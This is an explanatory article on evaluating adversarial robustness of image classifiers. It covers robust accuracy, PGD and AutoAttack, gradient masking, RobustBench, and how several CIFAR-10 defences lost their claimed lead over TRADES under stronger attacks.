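# Robust accuracy under boundary, neuron-based and adaptive attacks

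## Robust accuracy, and what a gain over a baseline means

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Its clean accuracy is the share of pictures it labels correctly in a test set that was not used for training. Much of the work on attacks uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplane, cat and ship, with 10,000 test images. An ordinary network labels about 95% of these correctly. But a carefully chosen change, too slight for a person to notice, can make the same network mislabel a photograph, and clean accuracy does not measure this weakness. The altered picture is called an adversarial image, and a defence is any change to a network or its training that is meant to make such images rarer.

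*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an altered image as adversarial if the classifier gets it wrong and its distance from the original is at most some small number $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. Two common measures of distance are the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of all the changes. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L-infinity. Each pixel stores its red, green and blue intensities as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the attacker may move each one up or down by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range. A large budget would make the test meaningless, because an attacker who can shift every value by half the range can turn any picture into the same flat grey.

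Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier $f$ labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$,

$$R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y_i\ \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon\big].$$

The bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Nobody can compute robust accuracy directly for an ordinary network, because at 8/255 a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with up to 17 permitted levels each, far too many combinations to try. Researchers therefore run an attack, a procedure that searches for one bad $x'$ per image, and count the images on which the attack fails. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) defines robust accuracy this way, using AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks.

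### PGD and adversarial training

Most attacks follow the gradient, the list of slopes that tells the attacker how the network's loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. The loss is a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the true label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step: it moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool. Its update is

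$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for the loss, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ for the projection back into the budget. In L-infinity the projection is plain clipping. Take a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. A pixel value of 100 that the gradient keeps pushing upwards goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and there it stays. The search usually begins at a random point inside the budget, and a careful attacker restarts it from several such points and keeps the worst result for each image. The same scheme works for other norms, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, set out: only the direction of the step and the shape of the projection change.

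Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. At each training step the program runs PGD on the current batch of images and then adjusts the weights to classify the altered versions correctly. Formally it looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

with PGD as an approximate solver of the inner maximum. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained at a budget of 8 had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Between the last three figures nothing about the network changed.

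### What the attacker may know

PGD is a white-box attack, meaning it needs access to the network's weights. In a decision-based attack, the attacker submits an image, sees only the predicted label, and tries again, sometimes more than 100,000 times per image. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial images on a substitute network, called the surrogate, and applies them to the target in the hope that both networks make the same mistakes.

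Robust accuracy can depend heavily on the attacker's access to the network. Seven-step PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 50.0% when it used the network's own gradients, but only to 64.2% when it used those of an independently trained copy. With gradients from a surrogate trained only on unaltered images, accuracy was 86.0%, only slightly below the network's accuracy without an attack. A defence with reported results only for such transfer attacks has therefore passed a much easier test. Carlini and colleagues hold that researchers should assume the attacker knows how a defence works, following the principle in cryptography that only the key may be secret. An attacker with white-box access can also run every decision-based and transfer attack, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as either.

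### Every attack gives an upper bound

An attack that finds an adversarial version of a picture shows that the model is not robust on that picture, but when an attack fails, a better search might still have found one. So the robust accuracy that any attack measures is at least as high as the true one. By contrast, an estimate of clean accuracy from a finite test set is as likely to be a little low as a little high.

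The bound holds only if the attack stays within the budget. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) corrected an earlier version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* because a bug had allowed changes ten times too large, so the robust accuracy in that version was not a valid bound. They now take the simple precaution of saving the finished adversarial images to disk and using a separate script to check them against the original defence.

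A second attack can tighten the bound, provided the tester combines results image by image and counts an image as lost if any attack succeeds on it. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives a tiny example. Of two test images, one attack fools the classifier only on the first and another only on the second. Each attack by itself yields a robust accuracy of 50%, and so does the usual habit of quoting the worst attack in the table. Together they leave nothing standing. Adding an attack to the pool can never raise the combined figure, because an image that one attack has already taken stays lost. (Classifiers that randomise their answers complicate this, since an image that fools the network once may not do so on a second try, and the tester then has to average over repeated runs.)

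Pooling the attacks also removes the common problem of two defences ranking differently under different attacks. Each defence gets one score, the number of images it still classifies correctly under all the attacks within the stated budget.

### The gain identity

The overestimate is measured robust accuracy minus true robust accuracy. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) introduced the same quantity under the name "obscurity". It is large when a model has many adversarial images that the attack fails to find, and it is never negative, for the reason just given.

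Now compare a new model with a baseline. For each of them, measured accuracy equals true accuracy plus overestimate. Subtracting the baseline's equation from the new model's gives

measured gain = true gain + (overestimate for the new model − overestimate for the baseline).

This is only bookkeeping, but it is easy to forget when reading a results table. Here it is with invented numbers, in per cent:

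| | Measured with PGD | True | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| New model | 56 | 46 | 10 |
| Difference | +6 | −2 | +8 |

A paper that published the first column would report a gain of six points, and its readers would adopt a model that is two points worse than the baseline. A weak attack distorts a comparison only when it overestimates one model's robust accuracy more than the other's. If PGD had overestimated both by ten points, both published figures would have been ten points too high, but the gain would have been correct.

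There are two reasons to expect that it will not be. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers tuned the existing attacks, and their default settings, on earlier defences. Those include the baseline but not the new model. Designers also usually check a new defence's score under some attack during development and keep the changes that raise the score.

Uesato and colleagues found that these gaps differ greatly between defences. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up an image before classification, kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under a transfer attack of the kind its designers had used. An adversarially trained network had 47% accuracy under white-box PGD. Uesato and colleagues then attacked both with SPSA, which estimates slopes by comparing the network's outputs at pairs of nearby points and so needs no gradient. PixelDefend's accuracy fell to about 10%. SPSA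 was less effective than PGD against the adversarially trained network, and succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. PixelDefend therefore went from appearing 28 points ahead to being about 37 points behind. The two starting figures were not comparable, because part of PixelDefend's lead came from facing an easier attack.

A stronger attack shows the minimum amount by which an older attack overestimated robust accuracy. If PGD leaves 56% of images correctly classified and another attack leaves 47%, PGD overestimated by at least nine points. The values in the true column of such a table remain unknown, because the stronger attack also overestimates robust accuracy to some extent.

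### Gradient masking

The main cause of unequal overestimates is gradient masking: the network's gradients stop being useful to an attacker while the adversarial images stay where they were. A saturated softmax is the simplest case. A classifier first computes one raw score per class, the logits $z$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities,

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

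With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to a wrong class's logit is that class's probability. If the true class's logit leads its nearest rival's by 5, the rival's probability is a little under 1%, and PGD has a nonzero gradient to follow. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so the classifier gives every image the same label as before, and its true robust accuracy doesn't change. But the lead is now 500, and the rival's probability is about $e^{-500}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then zero, and so is its sign, so PGD stays at its starting point and the attack fails.

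Large logits have made gradients vanish in real networks. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 482 on average in a defensively distilled network, against 5.8 in an ordinary one. Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax restored the gradients.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three other sources of masking: operations that have no usable derivative, randomness that makes each gradient a noisy sample, and very deep chains of computation in which gradients vanish or explode. Of the nine defences it examined from one year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, seven relied on such effects. Adversarial training with PGD, which is often the baseline, was not among the seven. If the new defence masks its gradients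 and the baseline does not, the bracket in the gain identity is positive and the measured gain overstates the new defence's improvement.

Some symptoms of masking are easy to test for. A single-step attack should not beat an iterative one, a gradient-free attack should not beat a gradient-based one, and random sampling should not find adversarial images that PGD missed. The success rate should rise with the perturbation budget and reach 100% when the budget is unlimited. If a defence fails one of these checks, either the defence has a problem or the test has a bug. Passing them proves less than many papers have assumed. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) present a counterexample, a defence for which the five usual checks do not settle whether masking is the main source of its apparent robustness. *Measuring the False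 Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree that differs between networks. This fits the identity better than a yes-or-no verdict, because a modest difference in masking can be enough to erase a gain.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect attack would leave some uncertainty about robust accuracy, because the test images are a sample. The standard error of a proportion $p$ on $n$ images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a robust accuracy of 55%, that is 0.5 percentage points on 10,000 images and 1.6 on 1,000. Athalye and colleagues used both sizes, attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 1,000 of the larger ImageNet photographs. On 100 images, the number Zhang and colleagues used, the standard error would be 5 points, which is small enough to establish a 50-point drop but too large to establish a 2-point gain.

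Papers nearly always test both models on the same images, so only the images on which the models disagree contribute to the gain. If only the new model is correct under attack on $b$ of the $n$ images, and only the baseline is correct on $c$, the gain is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. For example, if $b$ is 400 and $c$ is 300 out of 10,000, the gain is one point with a standard error of 0.26 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the models were tested on separate samples of 10,000 images, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, and the same gain could easily be noise. Calculating $b$ and $c$ requires a record of which images each model got wrong, but most results tables give only the totals.

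More images shrink this error. They do nothing to the overestimate, which would persist on a test set of a million.

### How settings move the figure

A robustness test depends on more than which attack it uses. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained three copies of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures with pixel values from 0 to 1, and attacked all 10,000 test images with twenty steps of PGD and three restarts. One copy had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

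| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The third model leads the second by 2.3 points at a budget of 0.1 and by 60 points at 0.2. The network and the data are small, so leads of this size can't be assumed to hold on CIFAR-10, but the dependence on the budget is general. Changing the budget changes the true robust accuracy itself, so figures from different budgets measure different quantities.

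The number of steps, their size and the number of restarts change only how much an attack overestimates robust accuracy, not the true robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, scored 93.2% under forty steps of PGD from one starting point and 89.3% under a hundred steps from twenty starting points. Step size can matter as much. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that, in tests on tabular security data, the conventional step size gave the weakest PGD of the five settings tried, and that ten-step PGD matched single-step FGSM only when the steps were at least five times larger.

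Among similar models, attack settings such as the number of restarts may shift every score by about the same amount. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 encoders by their response to ten-step PGD, once with one restart and once with five, and the two rankings had a rank correlation above 0.97. This supports comparisons within a family of models, but it is little evidence that the same holds for a defence that works by a new mechanism.

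Carlini and colleagues recommend checking an attack by doubling its number of steps. If this still lowers the robust accuracy, the attack had not converged. They expect white-box attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. The check cannot detect a saturated softmax, because PGD does not move there at all and doubling the steps leaves robust accuracy unchanged.

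## AutoAttack, the standard test

A tester who runs PGD has to choose a step size, a loss and a number of restarts, and a poor choice makes the defence look better than it is. Croce and Hein (2020) removed these choices in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance, so the user supplies only the network, the images, the norm and the budget. It counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Most papers on robust image classifiers now report robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

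### APGD and its two losses

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, or APGD, which adjusts its own step size. The first step is twice the budget, or 16 levels at a budget of 8, enough to carry a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. Each iteration takes an ordinary PGD step to a provisional point $z^{k+1}$ and then blends in some of the previous move:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^k+0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^k)+0.25\,(x^k-x^{k-1})\big).$$

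The last term is the momentum. It steadies the search in the early iterations, when the steps are large.

The program can halve the step at fixed checkpoints, which in a run of 100 iterations fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint raised the loss, which at the first checkpoint means fewer than 17 of 22. It also halves the step if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step was not halved there. After each halving, the search returns to the best point so far. Four halvings reduce the step from 16 levels to one, and the attack gradually shifts from searching the whole budget to refining one promising image.

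AutoAttack runs APGD once with the cross-entropy loss, which leaves it exposed to the saturated softmax. For the other version Croce and Hein designed a new loss, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=\frac{\max_{j\neq y}z_j-z_y}{s_1-s_3}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the true class, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. The value lies between −1 and 0 while the network is right and turns positive once a wrong class has overtaken the true one. If a defence multiplies every logit by some $\alpha>0$, the order of the classes stays the same and the factor cancels:

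$$\frac{\max_{j\neq y}\alpha z_j-\alpha z_y}{\alpha s_1-\alpha s_3}=\frac{\alpha\,(\max_{j\neq y}z_j-z_y)}{\alpha\,(s_1-s_3)}=\mathrm{DLR}(x,y).$$

If the logits are 6, 1 and −2, with the true class first, the loss is −5/8. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −500/800, which is the same number. Since this holds at every image, the gradients that the attacker follows are also the same. Adding a constant to all the logits also leaves the loss unchanged, because the numerator and denominator are both differences between logits.

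AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y)=\frac{z_t-z_y}{s_1-\tfrac{1}{2}(s_3+s_4)}.$$

Here $s_4$ is the fourth-largest logit. The denominator has to change because, with the old one, a target in third place would make the numerator equal to minus the denominator, and the loss would stay at −1. The program runs 100 iterations for each of nine targets. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes, and on larger datasets they are the nine with the highest scores on the unaltered image. Croce and Hein compared the two forms on 36 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, and targeting lowered the measured robust accuracy on 35 of them. For an adversarially trained network by Alayrac and colleagues, it fell from 62.0% to 56.3%.

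Changing the loss strengthens the attack more than the automatic step size does. Over 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, the best fixed-step PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with untargeted DLR, while APGD left 54.0% and 48.5%. When a fixed step clearly beat APGD, it was usually a step of twice the budget, on defences that mask their gradients. Croce and Hein liken PGD with such a large step to an informed random search.

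### FAB and Square Attack

PGD looks for the highest loss inside the budget. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, instead looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. It uses the gradients of the logits to approximate the boundary between the true class and a target class as a flat surface. In the L-infinity norm, the distance from an image to that surface is

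$$\frac{|z_y-z_t|}{\|\nabla z_y-\nabla z_t\|_1},$$

where the denominator is the sum of the absolute slopes. If the true class leads by 5 and the slopes sum to 200, the boundary should be about 0.025 away, a little over 6/255. The real boundary curves, so FAB has to recompute the estimate as it moves. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies both parts of the fraction by 100 and leaves the distance alone. AutoAttack runs FAB on nine targets as well, since the untargeted form needs the slopes of every class at every iteration, which is too expensive for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

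Square Attack uses no gradients, and AutoAttack includes it to test networks whose gradients are useless to an attacker. It uses the network's score for each class, which decision-based attacks do not have, and works by random search. At each step it changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if the scores move towards a mistake. It repeats this up to 5,000 times, with the squares shrinking as the search proceeds. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy is usually six to ten percentage points higher under Square Attack than under targeted APGD.

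The attacks run in the order given here, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Some images may be misclassified within the first 100 iterations, while an image that withstands every attack goes through 1,000 iterations of APGD, 900 of FAB and 5,000 Square Attack queries.

This is the standard version. A slower version, called plus, adds untargeted runs with random restarts. Another version, called rand, is for classifiers that randomise their answers. It runs APGD with the untargeted losses and averages the gradient over 20 runs of the network on the same image. It omits FAB, which stops on or just beyond the boundary, where a small random variation can undo the mistake. In their tests of randomised classifiers, Croce and Hein also ran a modified Square Attack, which kept a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. Cross-entropy gave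 better results than DLR on all nine randomised models, probably because it keeps lowering the network's confidence in the true class after the label has changed, so the noise doesn't undo the mistake.

### The 2020 evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 58 models (49 deterministic and nine randomised) from 35 papers. They used the defenders' own networks where they could get them and retrained the rest from released code. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for every model except one. (The paper's introduction mentions two exceptions, but its tables show one.) The exception was a network by Qin and colleagues, who had reported 52.81% using PGD with 200 iterations and 180 restarts. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.84%.

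The drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 of the 49 deterministic models, and more than 30 for eight of those. Seven of the nine randomised models also lost more than ten. Each drop is a lower bound on the original overestimate, apart from some noise where the defenders had tested on only part of the test set. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, most variants of adversarial training lost between two and five points, while the largest loss was 40. Because the drops were so uneven, comparisons among the published figures were unreliable by the gain identity. Several defences that had claimed the best robust accuracy at the time turned out to be less robust than Mądry and colleagues' network.

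Five of the CIFAR-10 results show why AutoAttack combines four attacks. All figures are robust accuracy in per cent, with perturbations bounded by 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

| Defence | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
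| Neural level sets (Atzmon and colleagues) | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| k-winners-take-all (Xiao and colleagues) | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Jacobian regularisation (Chan and colleagues) | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Replacement for cross-entropy (Pang and colleagues) | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

For the adversarially trained network, the ensemble gains only 0.24 points over targeted APGD alone. In each of the other rows, at least one attack fails badly. Atzmon and colleagues' network produces logits so large that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, and APGD with that loss lowers the clean accuracy of 81.3% by less than two points. The k-winners-take-all network replaces the usual activation function with one that keeps only the largest values in each layer, which makes its output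 jump as the image changes. FAB found no adversarial images for this network, and Square Attack did best. Targeted APGD was the most dependable of the four attacks. Over all the deterministic models, it was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while the largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 89 for APGD with cross-entropy and more than 70 for Square Attack.

On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, the most robust model was one that Zhang and colleagues had trained so that they could prove its robustness image by image. The proof covers 93.32% of the test images, and the model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so AutoAttack overestimates the model's true robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points. The CIFAR-10 networks in the table have no lower bound of this kind.

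### RobustBench

The public leaderboard built on AutoAttack has run since 2020. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that they admit only classifiers on which a fixed test is likely to work, so they exclude three kinds of defence.

- Classifiers whose gradient with respect to the image is zero almost everywhere, for instance because they first round the pixel values to a few levels. Gradient attacks get nowhere on these, and the usual remedy, a smooth stand-in for the rounding step, has to be designed afresh for each defence.
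- Classifiers with any randomness when they make a prediction. Averaging gradients over several runs is not always enough to attack them, and since the label can change from run to run, even the definition of robust accuracy is different.
- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each image before answering. The attacker would have to compute gradients through the whole loop, which is very expensive or impossible.

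Croce and colleagues argue that defences of these types often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They acknowledge that the rule may bias the leaderboard and promise to lift it if a reliable standard test appears. A new entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. Entries are marked "unverified" if only their designers have run AutoAttack on them.

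The k-winners-take-all network satisfies all three conditions, and AutoAttack still overestimated its robustness. When the organisers gave Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one, the network's robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. They then made AutoAttack show a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level reached by the gradient attacks. Other warnings appear if the program detects randomness or one of the other excluded features. The organisers also invite outsiders to attack the models listed in the RobustBench table with their own methods, and a separate column records the lowest robust accuracy from any source. For models that use ordinary adversarial training, such attacks have lowered robust accuracy very little. In an early copy of the table, with entries up to November 2020, the designers' own attack beat AutoAttack on five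 models, by between 0.01 and 0.06 points.

The best robust accuracy in that early copy, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in L-infinity, was 65.87%. Croce and colleagues also publish a list of downloadable models with their software. On 22 May 2026, a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues led that list, with a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The full leaderboard contains a few more models, but a June 2026 paper also ranks this network first. Another 2024 network follows with a robust accuracy of 73.10%. On 10,000 images, the gap of 0.6 points is about one standard error if the two figures are treated as independent, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

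### When "AutoAttack" means less than the full test

The full test is slow on large networks, and some researchers shorten it. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, adds a new final layer to existing robust networks and tests the result with parts of AutoAttack. Wang leaves out FAB as too weak to matter against these models, cuts the iterations from 100 to 40, and uses a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images. The first two changes follow the code that Bartoldson and colleagues released. Wang estimates that the resulting figures are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's.

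Dropping FAB probably changes the results little. In the 2020 evaluation, the full ensemble lowered the robust accuracy of most adversarially trained networks by only a few hundredths of a point more than targeted APGD did. The smaller sample matters more. On 2,500 images, a robust accuracy of 74% has a standard error of 0.9 points, which is larger than the offset Wang reports. That offset is in fact not constant, since Wang's figures for the four existing CIFAR-10 networks exceed RobustBench's by about 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and zero points.

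Wang argues that the offset cannot affect the comparisons because every model faces the same settings, but this is true only if the shortened test overestimates robust accuracy equally for the old and new versions of each network. Wang warns that the new layer obscures gradients, which the original networks do not, and therefore attacks it through two substitute networks and with Square Attack. The CIFAR-10 gains of 1.6 to 5.6 points are well above the 0.5-point offset, but two of the three CIFAR-100 gains are below one point, which sampling error or a slightly uneven attack could explain.

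A shortened test can also give a figure that is too low. The RobustBench tutorial runs only two of the four attacks on a network by Carmon and colleagues, using 50 images, and gets a robust accuracy of 52%, compared with 59.53% in the full test. Running fewer attacks cannot lower the score on a given set of images, so the difference must come from the sample, which has a standard error of seven points. A published "AutoAttack" figure is comparable with RobustBench's only if the paper used the standard version, with 100 iterations, on all 10,000 images.

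### For and against a fixed test

The main advantage of a fixed test is that independent groups can compare their results. It also prevents defenders from choosing a weak attack, whether by accident or on purpose. Many of the defenders in the 2020 evaluation had run PGD in good faith, and some had tried to follow published guidelines, but AutoAttack did better in almost every case even though it was not tailored to their defences.

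A weak attack can distort a comparison between models even when it is used on all of them, because it may overestimate some models' robustness more than others'. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports robust accuracy under ten-step PGD and AutoAttack for three adversarially trained ImageNet networks at 4/255. Under PGD, a ResNet-50, an older design, scored 39.98% and a large Swin transformer scored 61.33%. Under AutoAttack, they scored 34.96% and 59.56%. PGD had overestimated the ResNet's robustness by at least 5.0 points and the Swin's by at least 1.8. It therefore understated the Swin's lead by 3.2 points, which a reader could not have known from the PGD figures alone.

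One objection to AutoAttack is that Croce and Hein chose every setting before most of today's defences existed. Tests of k-winners-take-all show that when a network has one unusual component, the standard settings can do much worse than the same attack run with more effort. The code is also public, so a designer who tunes a defence against it may end up with a network that is harder to fool with these four attacks in particular. Croce and colleagues say they invite outside attacks because of this risk. A new attack would probably improve much less on existing ones against the usual baseline, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, where the best and second-best attacks known in 2021 differed by 0.03 points.

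Croce and Hein claim only that AutoAttack should be the minimum test for a new defence. It is good evidence for comparing two deterministic networks that differ in training data or size, since years of other attacks on such networks have changed its figures very little. It is much weaker evidence when the new defence adds a mechanism that the baseline lacks, and some defences with high AutoAttack scores have lost most of their measured robustness under an attack designed for them. The warning about Square Attack helps only if random search succeeds where gradients fail, so a mechanism that defeats both will produce a high score and no warning.

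## Four defences that lost their lead over TRADES

In 2019 and 2020, several research groups published CIFAR-10 defences with higher reported robust accuracy than TRADES, which was then one of the strongest variants of adversarial training. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, later tested all of these networks with the same set of attacks. As the attacks got stronger, four of the defences lost their leads and ended 17 to 52 points behind TRADES.

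### The baseline

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a network's errors under attack into two kinds: images that it gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie within the budget of a class boundary. TRADES trains against both by minimising

$$L(f(x),y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L(f(x),f(x')).$$

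The first term rewards ordinary accuracy. The second compares the network's output on the altered image with its output on the original, not with the true label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this term as a KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of class probabilities match. For each training image, the program takes ten PGD steps towards the $x'$ where they differ most. It starts from a tiny random shift because the gradient is zero at the original image. With the weight $1/\lambda$ set to 6, the network had a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 56.43% under 1,000 steps of PGD. Twenty steps had given 56.61%, so the attack had more or less converged.

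### What the four defences do

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) introduced Feature Scatter to avoid label leaking. An attack that uses the true label can leave a trace of that label in the perturbation, and a network in training may learn to classify by the trace instead of the image. Feature Scatter therefore generates its training images without using the labels. It shifts every image in a batch to a random point within the budget and compares the network's outputs for the shifted batch with those for the original one. The comparison uses an optimal-transport distance, which is the smallest total mismatch that can be achieved by pairing up the two sets of outputs. The mismatch of a pair grows as the directions of its two outputs move apart. One gradient step, as large as the whole budget, then moves all the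 images to increase this distance.

The network trains on the resulting images with label smoothing of 0.5, so it learns to put only about half of its probability on the right class and to spread the rest over the other nine. Zhang and Wang reported a robust accuracy of 70.5% under twenty steps of PGD, against 44.9% for Mądry and colleagues' method. The lowest figure they reported was 60.6%, under a hundred steps of PGD with a margin loss (the highest wrong logit minus the true one). Later comparisons use this as the paper's claimed robust accuracy.

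Zhang and Xu's Adversarial Interpolation moves each training image towards another image and adjusts its label to match. Its claimed robust accuracy was 68.70%, and a trained CIFAR-10 network is available with *PyTorch Code for "Adversarial Interpolation Training"*. Kim and Wang's Sensible Adversarial Learning aims to keep clean accuracy high by stopping the attack that generates the training images from pushing them across a class boundary. Its claimed robust accuracy was 57.23%. Jin and Rinard's Regularization defence adds a penalty to the training loss that discourages the network from changing its output between neighbouring points. Its claimed robust accuracy of 77.68% was by far the highest of the four. According to Croce and Hein, ICLR rejected both the Interpolation and the Sensible papers.

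### The leads, attack by attack

Liu and colleagues gave PGD and ODI 100 iterations each per image, split into four runs of 25. Both attacks used the margin loss and the same step-size schedule. Unlike PGD, ODI begins each run with two steps that push the logits in a random direction. A3, their own attack, learns good starting directions for each network and stops attacking the hardest images. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent. Its last two rows are MART and AWP, two other variants of adversarial training included for contrast.

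| Defence | Claimed | PGD | ODI | AutoAttack | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.43 | 54.02 | 53.31 | 53.08 | 53.01 |
| Feature Scatter | 60.60 | 54.63 | 42.91 | 36.62 | 36.31 |
| Interpolation | 68.70 | 66.72 | 49.35 | 36.45 | 36.21 |
| Sensible | 57.23 | 56.04 | 43.15 | 34.22 | 34.00 |
| Regularization | 77.68 | 52.77 | 19.73 | 1.35 | 0.89 |
| MART | 65.04 | 58.09 | 56.80 | 56.29 | 56.20 |
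| AWP | 60.04 | 60.55 | 60.23 | 60.04 | 59.98 |

Subtracting the TRADES row from each of the others gives the lead in percentage points:

| Defence | Claimed | PGD | ODI | AutoAttack | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Scatter | +4.2 | +0.6 | −10.4 | −16.5 | −16.7 |
| Interpolation | +12.3 | +12.7 | −4.0 | −16.6 | −16.8 |
| Sensible | +0.8 | +2.0 | −10.2 | −18.9 | −19.0 |
| Regularization | +21.3 | −1.3 | −33.6 | −51.7 | −52.1 |
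| MART | +8.6 | +4.1 | +3.5 | +3.2 | +3.2 |
| AWP | +3.6 | +6.5 | +6.9 | +7.0 | +7.0 |

Interpolation is the most troubling case, because its lead was slightly larger under an independent PGD test than in the original claim. Rerunning PGD on both networks with identical settings would have confirmed the wrong ranking. If A3 stands in for the best possible attack, PGD overestimated the robust accuracy of TRADES by 1.0 point and that of Interpolation by 30.5 points. By the gain identity, the lead that PGD measured is the gain under A3 plus the difference between these overestimates, or −16.8 + 29.5 = +12.7 points.

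The figures in the claimed column are the least comparable because each defence's designers chose their own attack. The TRADES figure comes from 1,000 steps of PGD, and the Feature Scatter figure from 100 steps with the margin loss. Sensible's claimed lead of 0.8 points was too small to mean much when the attacks differed. From the second column on, every network faces the same attack.

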